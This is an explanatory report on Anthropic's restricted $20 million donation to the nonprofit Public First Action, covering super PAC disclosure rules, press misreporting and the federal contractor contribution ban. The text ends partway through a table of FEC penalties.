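# Anthropic's restricted donation to Public First Action and its conflict with the Trump administration

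## Who are the groups involved, and how does money move between them?

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an American nonprofit whose allied campaign committees support candidates who favour AI safeguards. In April Anthropic disclosed that it had given the money on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. By then the company was in court with the Trump administration over a Pentagon finding that it posed a risk to the military's supply chain and a presidential directive telling federal agencies to stop using its products. Some press accounts linked the disclosure to this dispute and described it as an attempt to limit political damage. Judging that interpretation requires knowing something about the organisations and which of them must name their donors.

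Anthropic develops the Claude AI models. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* describes the company as an outlier in its industry because it has called for government rules on AI, including export limits on sensitive technology and a transparency framework that Anthropic designed.

### The nonprofit and the super PAC

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of tax-exempt organisation named after a paragraph of the US tax code. The paragraph covers groups "operated exclusively for the promotion of social welfare", but under long-standing Treasury regulations "exclusively" means something closer to "primarily", which allows some political activity. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide from the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, explains that a 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit if the lobbying serves its social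 welfare purpose. It may also work for or against candidates, as long as this does not become its primary activity. Guidance from the IRS, the federal tax agency, gives the same rule.

No rule sets the point at which an activity becomes "primary". The IRS looks at the facts of each case, weighing staff time, volunteers and the purposes of each activity as well as money. In 2013 it proposed firmer definitions, which drew a record number of public comments, but it never finalised them. Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. A federal appeals court added to the uncertainty in 2024 by applying a different test, under which a group may not have a substantial purpose other than social welfare. Chung doubts that the two tests differ much in practice.

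Individuals, companies and unions may give any amount to a 501(c)(4), but unlike gifts to a charity, these gifts are generally not tax-deductible. In its annual return to the IRS, the group reports the size of each gift of $5,000 or more. A rule in force since 2020 lets it omit the donors' names, which it keeps in its records in case the IRS wants to inspect them. A public section of the return lists the group's payments to political committees, so outsiders can eventually see where that money went without learning who the donors were.

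A super PAC is a political committee that spends money on elections independently of the candidates. Super PACs grew out of two 2010 court rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, last updated in 2016. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend their own funds on advertising that calls for a candidate's election or defeat. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, an appeals court held that the government may not cap contributions to a committee that only makes independent expenditures of this kind. A super PAC may not give money to a candidate or party, or coordinate its advertising with them.

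Most donors may give a super PAC as much as they like. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, lists the exceptions on its page *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*: foreign nationals, national banks, federally chartered corporations and federal contractors, which included Anthropic. A super PAC must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in a year. It must also report its larger advertising purchases within 48 hours, or within 24 hours just before an election, and say which candidate each one supports or opposes.

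When an organisation gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC must report that organisation as the donor. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, Company A gives money to Trade Association B without restricting its use, and B later gives to a super PAC. The super PAC's report lists B but not A. The same is true when B is a 501(c)(4).

The words "no restrictions" matter in that example. A company might instead give B the money with the instruction or understanding that it will go on to the super PAC, which campaign lawyers call earmarking. In the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*, Craig Holman, a campaign finance lobbyist for the watchdog group Public Citizen, said that a federal contractor who earmarked money this way would still break the law, though he thought the FEC was unlikely to act.

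A 501(c)(4) can also avoid most election reporting by running issue advertising, which discusses a policy and may name a politician but does not tell people how to vote. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, a nonprofit that praises or criticises a candidate's record on AI has to submit only its annual tax filing, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". However, according to the Congressional Research Service, an advertisement that merely refers to a candidate can still count as an "electioneering communication" if it runs in the period before an election, and a 501(c)(4) that pays for one may have to identify some of its donors to the FEC.

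### The Public First network

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, announced their project in late November 2025. A news digest from the Institute for Family Studies describes it as a new political vehicle with two super PACs that would promote AI safety and counter a $100 million spending campaign by the technology industry. The Washington Examiner reported that they planned to raise $50 million and fund both super PACs through an affiliated 501(c)(4).

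A month before the network launched, *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) named Stewart as chair of the new team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Stewart's role there indicates that the network did not start out as a vehicle for the president's opponents.

A third super PAC, Public First, soon joined the first two. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports that Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Public First works with both parties. Stewart leads the Republican committee and Carson the Democratic one, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a web page that compiles the network's FEC filings. In the first quarter of 2026, the Public First super PAC sent $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values, according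 to filings reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Journalists use "Public First" for the super PAC, the nonprofit and the whole network. Anthropic's $20 million went to the nonprofit, Public First Action.

When it announced the gift, Anthropic (2026) listed the policies that the group would work for:

- Transparency rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, so that the public can see how they manage risks.
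- A federal framework for governing AI, and until Congress enacts stronger safeguards, no preemption, which is the legal term for a federal law that overrides state laws.
- Export controls on AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of "authoritarian adversaries".
- Narrow regulation of the nearest dangers, which Anthropic takes to be biological weapons and cyberattacks that make use of AI.

Most of the fighting is over preemption, and the network's opposition to it is conditional. Carson told CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. The network objects to a federal law that overrides state rules and puts little in their place.

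According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), the network also uses a questionnaire to ask candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general about their positions on transparency, child protection, effects on workers, national security and whistleblowers.

Citation Needed mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic is paying for policies that would help its own business. Anthropic answers that the policies mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. The second point partly answers the usual version of the charge, that a large company wants rules only large companies can afford to follow. It is a weaker defense of the export controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors. Both the public case and Anthropic's commercial interest favor those controls,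 and outsiders can't easily tell which one motivates the company.

### Leading the Future

The rival network, Leading the Future, launched first, in August 2025, as a $100 million effort backed by Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain superiority in AI, along with the politicians who support them (Fortune, 2025). Its structure is similar to Public First's, with one super PAC for Democratic races (Think Big), one for Republican races (American Mission) and a nonprofit arm (Build American AI). The group says that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Leading the Future's own FEC filing shows $50.3 million, NOTUS reported, almost all of it from Brockman, his wife Anna, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each. Think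 Big and American Mission raised only about $750,000 more from outside the network. About $74 million of the claimed total therefore does not appear in the three super PACs' filings, and the group's statement is the only public evidence for it. That money may have gone to the nonprofit, which need not name its donors, or it may include pledges.

Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI in place of separate state rules. NOTUS calls the phrase an industry euphemism for blocking state laws, which the group's two leaders dispute. One of them, Josh Vlasto, pointed CNBC to the group's support for New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. But the group came to support the act after the governor had secured weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties, and it still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had pushed for the stronger version and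 was running for Congress. CNBC concludes that "pro-regulation" and "anti-regulation" are poor labels for the two sides, since both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. That seems right, although the two sides have a large disagreement over how much a federal law must contain before it may displace state laws.

Some watchdogs criticize both networks on the same grounds. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic's money with that of OpenAI's leaders and investors, and counts more than $180 million from AI companies and wealthy individuals to super PACs and "dark money" groups, its term for those that spend on elections without disclosing their sources. Campaign Legal Center objects to the scale and secrecy of the money, whichever policies it supports.

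### One dollar, three routes

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can spend company donations on policy advertisements. Public First Action did so on 12 February 2026, the day Anthropic announced its gift. Its first advertisement, which ran in Tennessee, supported two bills from the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. If such an advertisement avoids the pre-election period and does not tell people how to vote, the FEC does not receive the donors' names. The nonprofit's tax return will show a large gift without naming the donor. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million because Anthropic chose to publish it, but outsiders cannot tell whose money paid for the Tennessee advertisement.

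The nonprofit can also pass the dollar to a super PAC, which buys an advertisement for a candidate. In June 2026 Deseret News (2026) reported that Defending Our Values had spent nearly $880,000 in one week on advertisements for Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah who faced a primary, and that the committee's funds came from the nonprofit. Much more of this route is public, because the super PAC has to report the purchase within days and name Maloy as the beneficiary. Its regular reports also list its donors, but for money that came this way they list the nonprofit, not the nonprofit's own donors. The network's filings include, for instance, a $1 million gift from Public First Action on 24 February. The nonprofit's grant to the super PAC also counts as election spending, and the nonprofit has to report it on its tax return along with anything it spent on campaigns directly.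 The restriction on Anthropic's donation is supposed to prevent the money from being used this way. A spokesman for the network told CNBC that the $20 million is for educating the public about AI policy.

In the third route, an employee of the company gives directly to a super PAC, whose report lists the employee's name and employer. The ban on gifts from federal contractors applies to the company but not to its employees, as the Washington Examiner notes. In its filing for early 2026, Defending Our Values listed gifts of between $1,000 and $100,000 from a few employees of Anthropic and of the software company Adobe. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covers a much larger gift that followed in May from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

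The reports list donors' employers, so people who compile them often add up gifts by company, and the totals can mislead. Citation Needed shows $3,154,900 under "Anthropic PBC", the company's legal name, but the whole sum comes from six personal gifts, including Amodei's.

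## What did Anthropic announce in February 2026, and what did it disclose in April?

Reporters were asking about donations from Anthropic, and whether they would be legal, before Public First Action had received any. On 25 November 2025 the New York Times reported that senior Anthropic employees were discussing how the company could spend on politics, and that its executives would probably give to Carson's new network. The Washington Examiner then asked the network whether it would turn down money from Anthropic, which as a federal contractor could not lawfully contribute to federal candidates or political committees. Neither Carson nor a spokesperson would commit to refusing it. Anthropic did not respond when the paper asked whether it would donate.

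### The announcement of 12 February

Most of Anthropic's post announcing the donation is a general case for regulating AI. The company warned that people already use AI to automate cyberattacks, that future models might help someone produce dangerous weapons, and that powerful systems might act against their users' intentions. It cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. It then said it was giving $20 million to a "new bipartisan 501(c)(4)" that would educate the public about AI, promote safeguards and help keep the United States ahead of its rivals.

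A nonprofit could do all of that without taking part in elections. Other sentences in the post sound more political. Anthropic wrote that few organised efforts existed to "help mobilize people and politicians who understand what's at stake", while "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. It said Public First Action was "working to fill that gap". The best known of those opposing organisations, Leading the Future, exists largely to elect and defeat candidates. A reader could fairly conclude that Anthropic was funding the same kind of work for the opposite cause.

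Anthropic did not explain what it meant by mobilising politicians. The phrase could mean lobbying politicians who already hold office and advertising in support of their bills, or helping them win their next race. The post does not contain the words "election", "candidate" or "super PAC", and Anthropic did not mention the three super PACs allied with the nonprofit. It neither promised the money to candidates nor ruled that out, and it mentioned no condition on the gift.

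### How the press took it

Most reporters assumed that the money was for elections. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic would spend the sum "to back U.S. political candidates" who support regulating AI. Rozen attributed this to the company's statement, although Anthropic had not written that. The text of Birnbaum's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, is more precise than its headline and describes a donation to an advocacy group that backs congressional candidates.

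Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) wrongly called the recipient a super PAC. Anthropic had named a 501(c)(4). According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*, CNBC correctly described the recipient as a group pushing for AI regulation, but added that the group planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties in state and federal races.

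The network's conduct that day encouraged the assumption. Within hours of Anthropic's post, it announced advertising for two Republican senators. Public First Action itself paid for the campaign supporting Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was running for governor. Defending Our Values, the Republican super PAC, handled the advertisements for Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who was seeking re-election. Birnbaum reported that the advertisements would feature Blackburn's work on children's online safety and Ricketts's support for export controls that keep AI chips from China. Public First Action would not say what the campaigns cost, and it had not disclosed any money beyond Anthropic's $20 million. Reporters therefore connected the donation to the two campaigns.

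A week later, on 19 February, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a political action committee "backed by Anthropic PBC" was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom Leading the Future was trying to keep out of Congress. The committee was Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic arm. The rival side had already spent $1.1 million on advertisements and messages attacking Bores, and Bloomberg described the Manhattan district as the first battleground between rival AI companies. Under the restriction Anthropic later described, none of the company's $20 million could have paid for this spending.

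Anthropic and Public First Action let the label stand for about two months.

### Transformer's question in April

The restriction became public because Transformer, a newsletter that covers AI policy and politics, asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Anthropic restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections." The spokesperson added that the gift was "exclusively in support of its mission to educate the public on AI policy" and to promote safe and responsible AI.

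Transformer's resulting story, *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, came out between Monday 13 and Wednesday 15 April 2026. The story said new quarterly campaign filings were due that week, and the FEC released them that Wednesday, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

Transformer reported that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had previously disclosed the restriction, even though several prominent articles, including its own, had treated Anthropic as a funder of super PACs. It argued that the ambiguity had probably helped the network, which looked like a credible rival to Leading the Future as long as people thought Anthropic was paying for its campaigns. Transformer did not report that anyone had deliberately kept the restriction quiet.

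The disclosure left open who was paying for the network's election work. By mid-April the three super PACs had reported $3.48 million in spending, but the filings then available showed only one contribution from Public First Action, of $50,000 to Defending Our Values. Carson had told the New York Times in February that his group had raised nearly $50 million. Transformer put three questions about this to the network's spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez:

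- Did Carson's figure refer to the nonprofit or to the super PACs?
- How much had each of the groups raised so far?
- What share of Public First Action's contributions could it use for election spending?

Rivera-Rodriguez's statement answered none of them. The third matters most here, because the answer would have shown how much unrestricted money the nonprofit held.

In a follow-up a week later, *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Transformer calculated from the new filings that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs. Anthropic had barred the use of its gift for elections, so Transformer reasoned that this money must have come from other donors, whose names nobody outside the organisation knew. Public First Action said its general policy is not to comment on its donors.

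Citation Needed dates the early $50,000 transfer to December and the others to February: $1 million on the 17th, $1.5 million on the 23rd and $3 million on the 24th. The super PACs therefore received nearly all of their first-quarter money from the nonprofit within twelve days of Anthropic's announcement. The timing does not show that any of it was Anthropic's, because the publicity could have brought in other donors, or Public First Action may have had the money already. If Carson's figure of nearly $50 million covered the nonprofit and included Anthropic's gift, other donors had given it almost $30 million, several times what it passed on.

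### The wording of the three statements

On 21 July, Anthropic announced a second $20 million for Public First Action and described its first gift again. In that post, Anthropic (2026) said neither donation could go towards influencing "the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office". This appears to be the first time the company stated the restriction in its own publication. Its three accounts differ as follows.

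| | 12 February | Mid-April | 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Post on its website | Spokesperson's reply to Transformer | Post on its website |
| Gifts covered | First | First | First and second |
| Purpose | Public education about AI, safeguards, American leadership in AI | Educating the public on AI policy, promoting safe and responsible AI | "Public education and policy mission" |
| Elections excluded | None mentioned | "Federal elections" | Elections of candidates for federal, state or local office |
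| Public First Action described as | "Bipartisan" | A 501(c)(4) | "Nonpartisan" |

The largest difference between the April and July statements is over state elections. This matters for Blackburn's campaign because Blackburn, a sitting US senator, was running for governor of Tennessee, a state office. Read literally, the April statement would have let Public First Action spend Anthropic's money to help elect Blackburn, while the July statement would not. Anthropic said the July statement also covered the February gift.

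Whether Anthropic's money could pay for the advertisements that Public First Action launched on 12 February may depend on which elections the restriction covered. If it covered only federal elections, the nonprofit could have used the money for the advertisements even if they were meant to win Blackburn votes. If it also covered state elections, the nonprofit could have used the money only if the campaign counted as issue advertising. The Tennessee advertisement promoted two bills that Blackburn was sponsoring in the Senate, which supports counting the campaign as issue advertising. On the other hand, the group announced the campaign as support for Blackburn, and Reuters and CNBC both took it as backing for a candidate.

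Anthropic has not explained the change in wording. The spokesperson may have given a short answer to a narrow question. Transformer had asked about a law on federal contractors that concerns federal elections, and the reply covered federal elections. Anthropic and Public First Action may also have widened the restriction between April and July, or Anthropic may have drafted broader terms for the second gift and then described both gifts in the same language. The first explanation is the simplest and requires no change in the agreement.

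The April wording may be broader in another respect. A drive to register voters who care about AI could influence a federal election without favouring any candidate. The April phrase "federal elections" would seem to rule that out, while the July ban on influencing "the election of any candidate" might not. The July wording also leaves out ballot measures, which have no candidates. Each statement rules out something the other may allow, which is a reason to treat both as summaries of the restriction and not as its text.

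In the July post, Anthropic was also more open about politics in other ways. It wrote that it needed "policymakers and candidates to put forward measures that mitigate risks". It still hoped to influence what candidates promised, while telling the group not to spend Anthropic's money on getting them elected.

### Did anyone correct the February stories?

Transformer came closest to a correction, acknowledging that it, like other outlets, had made the mistaken assumption in its earlier coverage. Semafor's article still called the recipient a super PAC on 1 May, two weeks after the disclosure, and carried no correction. There is no sign that Reuters or Bloomberg corrected their February stories either.

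Some later coverage was more accurate. In February, Reuters had written that the money would back candidates, but in July its *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) called Public First Action a "lobbying organization". Axios (2026) reported the restriction alongside the second gift, though it summarized the terms as a ban on influencing the election of "any particular candidate" and omitted that they covered state and local races.

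Some other sources kept giving the original account. The abstract of a May story from Bloomberg (2026) describes a network of super PACs "funded by Anthropic PBC". In late September, Campaign Legal Center still listed Anthropic among the companies and individuals whose donations were part of "an open effort to elect candidates". In October, Citation Needed still described the network, and the Public First super PAC in particular, as funded "chiefly" by the company.

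Some of these descriptions are less accurate than others. Anthropic is the largest known donor to the nonprofit at the head of the network, so it may well be the chief funder of the network as a whole. But describing the super PACs as Anthropic-funded contradicts what the company has said since April, and no filing supports it. The filings show transfers from Public First Action and personal gifts from Anthropic's staff. A writer who distrusts the restriction could reasonably argue that the label still fits because a large gift for one purpose frees other money for another, but these descriptions do not make that argument.

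### What is not public

Neither party has published a gift agreement, and outsiders don't know whether they signed one. The restriction might be a clause in a contract, a line in a letter that came with the money, or an understanding that someone wrote down later. Outsiders have only the spokesperson's reply in April, the post in July and the network's brief comment to CNBC.

The date of the restriction is also unknown, and it matters more. In April the spokesperson said that Anthropic "restricted" its donation but did not say when. In July the company wrote that both gifts "were made exclusively" for education and policy work, which implies that the condition applied from the start. The Washington Examiner had also raised the contractor problem before the gift, and a company with federal contracts would normally have its lawyers review a $20 million payment to a political group. Anthropic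 therefore probably attached the restriction when it made the gift. But every statement to that effect came after Transformer's question, and no document from February supports it.

If Anthropic instead added the condition in March or April, Transformer's calculation about the $5.5 million would no longer hold. Public First Action made those transfers in February, and without the restriction it could have used Anthropic's money for them. It is also unclear when the money arrived. Anthropic wrote on 12 February that it "is contributing" the sum, which does not establish whether it had already paid or paid all at once.

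Neither party has said whether, under the donation's terms, influencing an election includes only advertisements that ask for votes or also those that praise a politician a few weeks before polling day. Nor have they said whether Public First Action keeps Anthropic's money in a separate account, whether it may use the money for salaries and fundraising that also serve the super PACs, whether it must report its spending to Anthropic, or what Anthropic could do if the group broke the condition.

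## Why does it matter that Anthropic was a federal contractor?

In April, Transformer asked about a law that bars federal contractors from giving anything to super PACs. Since the court rulings of 2010, American companies without federal contracts have been free to give a super PAC $20 million. If Anthropic counted as a contractor in February 2026, its donation may have been lawful only because it was restricted.

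### What the law forbids

Congress first passed the contractor ban in 1940, among reforms meant to stop party bosses from exploiting government contractors, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2022). The current version is section 30119 of title 52 of the U.S. Code, *Contributions by Government contractors*. It applies to anyone who contracts with the United States or a federal agency to provide personal services, supply materials or equipment, or sell land or buildings, if at least part of the payment comes from money appropriated by Congress. Contractors may not "directly or indirectly" give money or anything else of value to a party, a committee or a candidate, "or to any person for any political purpose or use". The law also bans promising such a gift, even implicitly, and knowingly asking a contractor for one.

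The FEC's regulations, published in the eCFR as *Federal Contractors*, define the period of the ban more exactly. The ban starts when negotiations begin or when the agency sends out its request for proposals, whichever is earlier. It ends when the contractor completes the work or negotiations end, whichever is later. A modification of an existing contract also counts as a contract. The ban covers only contractors that deal directly with the federal government, so a company that sells only to a state agency can donate, even if the state pays it with federal money.

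A 501(c)(4) nonprofit is not a party or a candidate, and it is not normally a political committee, so the ban covers a gift to one only through the phrase "any person for any political purpose or use". Neither section 30119 nor the FEC's contractor rules define that phrase. On the broadest reading, it could cover money for lobbying on a bill. The FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* suggests a narrower reading. It describes a ban on "contributions and expenditures", and its example of a forbidden expenditure is an advertisement that expressly calls for a candidate's election or defeat.

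The ban also applies only to federal elections. The FEC's regulations explicitly exempt money given in connection with state and local races, although the statute itself refers to candidates for "public office", without the word "federal".

Two exceptions let a contractor's people take part in elections even though the company cannot. Its officers, employees and shareholders may give their own money, as Anthropic's chief executive did with the $1 million gift that Baeza Garcia reported. The company may also set up a political action committee and pay its running costs, while employees fund its donations to candidates. AnthroPAC, which Anthropic registered in April 2026, is such a committee, according to *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics* (Oramas, 2026).

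### Why the courts have accepted it

The leading case is *Wagner v. FEC*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2015. The plaintiffs were individuals with government contracts who wanted to contribute to federal campaigns. They argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech and treated them unfairly, because a consultant with a federal contract could not give her own money while an executive of a large corporate contractor could.

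The court upheld the ban. Justia's *Wagner v. Federal Election Comm'n* (2015) gives two reasons, to prevent the exchange of contracts for contributions, or the appearance of it, and to keep public administration based on merit. The judges reviewed the history of federal and state efforts against corruption and, according to the FEC's account of the ruling, found "substantial evidence" that individuals and firms were still testing the limits of such bans.

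*Wagner* concerned gifts to candidates and parties, and the judges did not decide whether Congress may also stop contractors from giving to super PACs, as a LexBlog commentary noted at the time. The argument against extending the ban relies on *Citizens United*, where the Supreme Court reasoned that spending independent of a candidate does not corrupt the candidate. By that reasoning, a contractor's gift to a group that only spends independently should not corrupt anyone either. According to Mondaq's *FEC Punishes Major Oil Company for Super PAC Contributions*, the oil company Marathon made this argument to the FEC after giving to super PACs but then agreed to pay $85,000, so the case did not settle the question.

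The FEC holds that the ban covers super PACs. The concern that contracts be awarded on merit reasonably supports this position, because an official can reward a contractor for a large gift to a friendly super PAC about as easily as for a cheque to a campaign. A company relying on the opposite view would have to be willing to become the test case.

### Does the April wording match the ban?

Anthropic told Transformer that it had restricted its donation "from being used to influence federal elections". That wording fits the law. The FEC's rules apply only to federal elections, and section 30119 describes the purpose of the employee-funded committees it permits as "influencing" the election of people to federal office. A lawyer trying to keep a donation outside the ban could well have chosen those words.

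Anthropic's lawyers therefore likely had the contractor ban in mind, but this is an inference, because Anthropic has not publicly given the ban as its reason. The spokesperson was also responding to a question about the ban, and the question may have shaped the answer more than the terms of the gift did.

The July wording is harder to explain this way because it also excludes state and local elections, on which federal law allows contractors to spend. Anthropic may have wanted a margin of safety, or a simple rule so that Public First Action wouldn't have to sort its spending by type of election. It may also have had reasons unrelated to contracting, such as not wanting to appear to back any candidates.

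### The warning before the gift

The Washington Examiner had described the legal problem in late 2025, when the donation was still a possibility. It was concerned that a contractor's money could pass through the new network's nonprofit to a super PAC and reach a federal election without the public knowing.

The paper also quoted Taylor Lincoln, a research director at Public Citizen, whose main example was Koch Industries in the 2012 elections. A Koch subsidiary, Georgia-Pacific, held more than $50 million in federal contracts to supply the Defense Department with toilet paper, while Koch Industries, according to the Examiner, put $274 million through nonprofits that do not name their donors. Two of those groups later paid $190,000 in fines. The example has two weaknesses as a precedent for Anthropic. The fines were for failing to report spending properly, not for breaking the contractor ban.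 The contracts also belonged to a subsidiary of the company that the Examiner identified as the source of the money, whereas Anthropic held its Pentagon agreement and made its donation in its own name.

In the end, Anthropic did not give anonymously. The Examiner could not know whether the donation would come with conditions, and the law treats a donation with conditions very differently from one without them.

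### Three versions of the $20 million

If Anthropic had given the money on the understanding that Public First Action would pass it to a super PAC, the donation would have been unlawful because Anthropic was a federal contractor. The ban on contractor contributions covers indirect ones, and the FEC applies it to super PACs. Craig Holman, the Public Citizen lobbyist whom the Examiner interviewed, took the same view of earmarked money. The understanding would not have to be in writing, but it would be hard to prove without a document or a witness. Anthropic could still have raised the constitutional argument that *Wagner* left open, but it would have been asking a court to reject the FEC's reading of the law.

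Public First Action would also have had a legal problem if it had asked for the money. The law against soliciting contractors applies only to people who do so knowingly, but the network's leaders would have found it hard to claim they did not know about Anthropic's Pentagon contract, because the Examiner's article described it and quoted Carson.

The disputed case is a gift without conditions. If Public First Action had received the $20 million on those terms, mixed it with other donations and later decided to send part of the total to its super PACs, Anthropic could have argued that it gave to a social welfare group with a large public education programme, that it did not control what happened next, and that the contribution to the super PACs was the nonprofit's own. Disclosure practice partly supports this view, because a super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor when the original giver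 placed no restrictions on the money.

A critic would answer that Congress wrote "indirectly" into the law to catch this kind of arrangement, and that a donor who knows where the money is likely to go has given it for a "political purpose or use". Two public statements would have supported that argument in Anthropic's case. Carson told the Examiner that he had talked with donors inside and outside the industry about the need to check the "unmatched election spending" of the other side, and Anthropic's February post had presented the group as a counterweight to political organisations on the other side. Neither statement proves that Anthropic intended its money for elections, but together they would have made it hard for the company to say that it had not thought of the possibility.

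Holman said he had filed many complaints with the FEC alleging that contractors put money into elections indirectly, and that none had led to enforcement. That record does not resolve the dispute, because the commission may have thought the gifts lawful, lacked evidence about the donors' intentions, or failed to agree. The complaints suggest that a donor is unlikely to be punished, but they produced no ruling it can rely on.

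Anthropic says it prohibited Public First Action from using the donation for federal elections. If it did, and the group complied, the donation was not a direct or indirect contribution to a federal campaign. It would be unlawful only under the broadest reading of "political purpose", which would also bar contractors from paying for policy advocacy, and the FEC does not describe the ban that way.

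That protection applies only if Anthropic set the condition when it gave the money. If the company gave without conditions in February and added the restriction only after Transformer's question, the gift would still fall into the disputed category, because a later correction does not erase a mistake. When the Hamilton Company, a maker of laboratory equipment, gave $300,000 to a super PAC while holding federal contracts, the FEC imposed a penalty even though the super PAC returned all the money. A dated gift agreement would therefore be better evidence of the timing than either of Anthropic's later statements.

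### Was Anthropic a contractor in February 2026?

The three versions matter only if the ban applied to Anthropic at the time. The Examiner stated without qualification that it did, because the Defense Department had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That is probably right, but the form of the agreement leaves some doubt.

Anthropic described the award as a "two-year prototype other transaction agreement with a $200 million ceiling". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that the Pentagon uses these legally binding agreements to pay for research and prototypes without following all the rules for traditional contracts. The name comes from the law authorising them, in which Congress described them as transactions other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Anthropic's lawyers could have argued from that wording that the company had no "contract"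 in the sense of the ban. They could also have argued that experimental AI systems do not fit neatly under "personal services" or "material, supplies, or equipment".

Several points favour treating Anthropic's agreement as a federal contract. Section 30119 covers "any contract", and Congress wrote it to prevent companies from buying favour with the officials who pay them, a danger that exists whatever the agreement is called. The FEC's definition of a contract includes any negotiated or advertised procurement, and the procurement database HigherGov lists Anthropic's agreement as competed, with a full and open award following a solicitation. The Pentagon office responsible, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, also announced "contract awards" to the leading AI companies (CDAO, 2025).

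The FEC has also been unsympathetic to companies that say they did not realise they were contractors. Hamilton contended that it had never bid for or won a government contract through a request for proposals, but it still signed a settlement, the FEC's *Conciliation Agreement* (2022), stating that it had broken the law. *Corporations Beware! FEC Leaves Small Business in Crosshairs*, a commentary published by the law firm Wiley, illustrates how far the agency's reading might go with a deliberately absurd example, a bakery that sells a tray of pastries to a customer who turns out to be buying them with federal funds. A company with a nine-figure defence agreement could not expect more lenient treatment.

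The FEC does not appear to have ruled on whether the ban covers other transaction agreements. Anthropic could not have obtained an advisory opinion before donating, because the commission had too few members to issue one. A careful company would have assumed that the ban applied.

The size of the agreement does not affect this conclusion, because the contractor ban has no minimum value. HigherGov lists an amount of up to $1,999,998 alongside the Pentagon's announced value of $200 million, so the government may have committed much less than the headline figure.

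Anthropic's other federal sales might settle whether it was a contractor, however lawyers classify its prototype agreement with the Pentagon. In its July 2025 announcement, Anthropic said that its first federal deployments had begun more than a year earlier, and it mentioned Claude Gov, a line of models for government customers. If any agency was buying these models directly under an ordinary contract in February 2026, Anthropic was a contractor. Sales through another company are different because the FEC's rules require the "basic contractual relationship" to be with the United States. Much of the military's use of Claude came through Palantir, a data analytics company that integrated the model into its own systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Palantir has the contract with the government for that use. The guide describes the $200 million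 pilot, in which the Pentagon used Claude to analyse imagery and intelligence data, as separate from the Palantir partnership.

The legal status of the February gift depends on whether Anthropic was a contractor when it gave, so the government's later break with the company could not change it. The two-year agreement would ordinarily have run until the summer of 2027, and the ban would also have covered the period of any negotiations over changes to it.

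Anthropic may no longer have been a federal contractor when it made the second gift, in July. By April, Oramas was describing the Pentagon contract as cancelled, and DW, the German broadcaster, later reported that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from a new set of AI agreements. If the company had no other federal contract and was not negotiating for one, it may have been free to give to super PACs like any other corporation. It still restricted the July gift, and in broader terms than the first. Perhaps some contracts survived, or Anthropic hoped to win government work again and did not want a large election contribution on its record. It may also always have had reasons besides the contractor ban for staying out of elections.

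### How the FEC punishes violations

Contractors who break the ban face modest fines, if any. Campaign Legal Center's *FEC Fines Government Contractor that Gave Hillary Clinton Super PAC $200,000* reports the outcome of what was apparently the first successful complaint over a contractor's gift to a super PAC. Campaign Legal Center brought the complaint against Suffolk Construction, a Massachusetts builder that had given to a group supporting Hillary Clinton. Political Law Briefing reported that the largest penalty for this offence as of 2021 was against a disaster response firm in Florida, which had given most of the money to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump. Another FEC *Conciliation Agreement*, with a company called MEI Services, shows similar proportions.

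| Contractor | Unlawful contributions | Penalty | Penalty as a share of the contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffolk Construction | $200,000 | $34,000 | 17% |
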